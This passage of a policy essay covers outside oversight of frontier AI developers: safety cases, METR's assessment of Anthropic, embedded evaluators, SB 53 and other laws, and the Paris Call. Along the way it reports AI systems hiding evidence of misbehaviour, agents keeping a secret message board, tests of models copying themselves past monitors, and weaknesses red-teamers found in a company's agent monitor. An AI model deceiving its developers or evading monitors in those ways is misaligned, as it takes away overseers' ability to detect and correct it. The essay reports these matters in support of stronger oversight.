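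Anthropic's risk reports are a partial example of what they had in mind. The August report is 186 pages long, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and includes the unreleased Model 2. But it covers events only up to 15 July, a month before publication, which Mowshowitz thinks is now quite a long time.

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this model could not copy itself out of our data centre", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. One smaller claim might be that monitors would notice an attempt, supported by a test in which they caught 98 of the 100 attempts that testers told the model to make. Outsiders can criticise this argument without access to the model, for example by asking whether a model that detects it is being tested would make weaker attempts than one that doesn't.

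The developer should not publish how the other two attempts succeeded, because an attacker could repeat them. The model might repeat them too, since companies train AI systems on public text. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should therefore treat the tools that record the systems' behaviour as critical to security.

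Wide research access would let outside scientists question a model, read its reasoning or retrain a copy while the weights stay on the company's machines. The danger is distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on the model's answers. If 200 researchers each asked 10,000 questions, they would collect two million answers, perhaps enough to train a good imitation. The company could log the questions and limit how many each account can ask, so that a thief would need many dishonest researchers instead of one.

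Developers could also publish their alignment methods and keep their other research closed, but the two are hard to separate. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgments of which behaviour was better. They intended it partly as safety research, and it later helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. Methods that only detect bad behaviour are less likely to help rivals build more capable systems.

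### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough trial so far of showing outsiders information the public can't see. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, the information they saw included test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, its number of staff, and which advances it credited to whom. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff on an agreed range of topics that excluded especially sensitive ones. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

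METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but this estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no serious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the work.

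Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. In return, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's cuts to them by saying that the evidence could speed up rivals and, according to ETV Bharat, that it was commercially sensitive. Outsiders might also want to prevent a faster race, but protecting revenue is a concern only for the company, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Readers can't tell how many of the cuts each reason explains.

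Outsiders can compare the estimate of 1.7 that Anthropic published with its model Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9, which METR says is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. If Anthropic ever sells those models, outsiders will be able to test whether the scores were right. They can't check the 80% at all. METR's text, which uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, includes a table of the evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. METR admits in the text that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

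METR's judgment deserves some trust. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they changed their minds after seeing the evidence. A conclusion can also be useful without the evidence behind it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the report with Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days after the report, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

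Reports on whether a company can control its AI agents need fewer redactions than reports on why its research is speeding up. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against those companies, all of which took part. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An evaluator can explain whether a company's agents could escape its control without explaining how to train them, but it is much harder to explain why research is speeding up without helping others to speed up too.

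Redactions at least show readers that something is missing. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in its February 2026 risk report, but METR found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence that it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### Evaluators who stay

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to its internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. The terms, described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, exclude customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. McCandlish said this arrangement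 is separate from the November assessment, which began earlier.

Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

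According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. But bank inspectors work for the government, and a bank can't choose them or send them away, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably take back its laptops.

A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks in 2026 trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found a number of new weaknesses. An earlier three-week test at Anthropic also found several. Companies can fix such weaknesses before disclosing them publicly, so giving outside evaluators this kind of access does the companies little harm.

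### What the law requires

Three laws require, or will soon require, developers to disclose information about their most capable AI systems. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet them. The EU's postponement of its human oversight duty did not affect the duties for these models.

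| | Internal deployment | Incident reports | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and send the state summaries of their assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger | Protects staff responsible for critical safety risks, and requires an anonymous internal channel |
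| RAISE Act | Largely follows SB 53 | Within 72 hours | Adds no protection of its own |
| EU AI Act and code | Duties apply to models placed on the EU market, so a purely internal model may fall outside them | Under the code, a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the Act since August 2026 |

SB 53 already requires companies to give the state some information that they don't have to reveal to rivals. A company must publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to others, but not when it only uses the model internally. Anthropic therefore did not have to publish a report about Model 2, but it did have to cover the risks of internal use in its summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A company that redacts a published document must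 describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a spy stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under SB 53, but would have five days to report it under the EU code. Anthropic's eleven months without some of its bioweapon filters would not count as a critical safety incident either. The attack on Hugging Face might, depending on whether the agents' secret message board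 counts as deceiving OpenAI.

SB 53 also lets each company write the safety framework it must follow. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a company can satisfy the law by promising little. The European Commission has more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, appoint its own experts to evaluate a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

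California's SB 53 protects a safety researcher who warns the state attorney general of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It doesn't protect someone who tells the press, so the insiders who spoke to Axios took a risk. It may also not cover an engineer who trains models and has no safety duties. The state's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a breach of the law to the government, but a company can build something dangerous without breaking the law.

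Federal action could weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. People who want AI regulated were already debating whether to accept a federal override of state laws in return for national rules. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued in October 2025 for national rules on transparency and testing that would replace state law on those subjects only. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have since signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, UA.News reports, but such an agreement is easier to abandon than a statute.

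### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* goes well beyond these rules. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and lets the government block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

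A 90-day wait would leave just enough time for one thorough investigation like METR's, which took 78 days. With no wait in place, Anthropic finished training two more models in roughly the same period. But 90 days is only half of the six months that Bostrom imagined for control work, and a wait achieves nothing if evaluators find a serious problem and nobody has the power to extend the wait.

In December, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Large companies can afford inspectors and lawyers more easily than small ones, and a government that can block training might protect whoever is already ahead. But a rule that applied only to developers of much stronger models would fall hardest on the leaders, including Anthropic. Lawmakers can also spare small companies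 by setting a revenue threshold, as they did in SB 53.

A leaked draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress is better evidence for the charge. Mowshowitz reports that it would override significant parts of state law. According to Calvin, it also seems to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a company's systems, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for a power to block risky training. Mowshowitz thinks the draft has some good provisions but is not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei replied to Calvin at length, citing the company's support for SB 53 and its delay of Mythos as costly choices.

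### The Paris Call

Oversight in one country can't reach developers in another. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists ten companies that also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

The signatories' promises closely follow the idea of selective disclosure. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers promised to tell the public about their systems' capabilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, and to build ways to shut the systems down. Governments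 plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also promised stronger early warnings of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* compares the proposed records of an agent's instructions, tools and decisions to an aircraft's black box.

These promises are not enforceable. Diario Huarpe notes that the text contains no sanctions or binding deadlines and creates no international authority that could order a company to stop a model. Developers keep practical control over the checks, so a lot depends on who decides which results are sensitive.

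Britain, Japan and the United States are also not among the signatories, although the British and Japanese prime ministers and the US Treasury secretary took part in the talks. Nor are China, Google and Meta. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that nobody officially represented the European Union, which has the strongest legal powers of any body in this field. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain intends to raise the subject at the G20 in 2027.

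### Where selective disclosure could fail

Evaluators may soften their findings to keep their access. METR's record is fairly reassuring, since Anthropic gave it far more access after it had publicly criticised the February risk report. METR also takes no payment for this work, though METR's *Featured Research* says that companies supply it with access and tokens. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. An evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it reviews would have more to lose by criticising them. A government could fund evaluators through a levy on every large developer and assign them itself, so that no company could drop a critic.

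Regulators can fail even if nobody bribes or flatters them. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and it will learn about the internal risks of AI from summaries that the companies write. A national regulator may want its country's leading company to win. A legislature is a useful second audience because it includes people who want to embarrass the government. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants Congress to ask for METR's full report. Members could read it in a closed session, which would keep it from rivals as long as nobody leaked it.

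Each additional person who sees a company's secrets is someone else a rival could bribe, hack or persuade. METR had two security incidents in 2026, when attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Governments have had worse breaches. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers had taken the records of more than 20 million people. These risks are a strong reason to let inspectors view information on a company's own systems instead of sending them copies. Six evaluators using Anthropic's laptops add little to the risk already posed by the company's staff, but a complete copy of its training methods in a government archive would give attackers a new target.

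Governments that hide their own projects are the hardest problem. The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a US state can't inspect a classified federal laboratory. Citizens would have to rely on the few legislators who receive secret briefings, as they did with the atomic bomb. Foreign governments would know even less, because satellites could show them a large data centre but not what it was training.

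Arms control offers a partial precedent. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to check whether a sealed container held weapons plutonium. The instruments measured the contents, but a barrier hid the readings and showed inspectors only a red or green light, so they learned nothing about the weapon's design. The countries built prototypes but never agreed to use them. An AI version would need a test that both sides trusted to distinguish a dangerous training run from a harmless one. Such a test will be hard to build if even a developer's own tests no longer measure its models' progress, as has happened at Anthropic.
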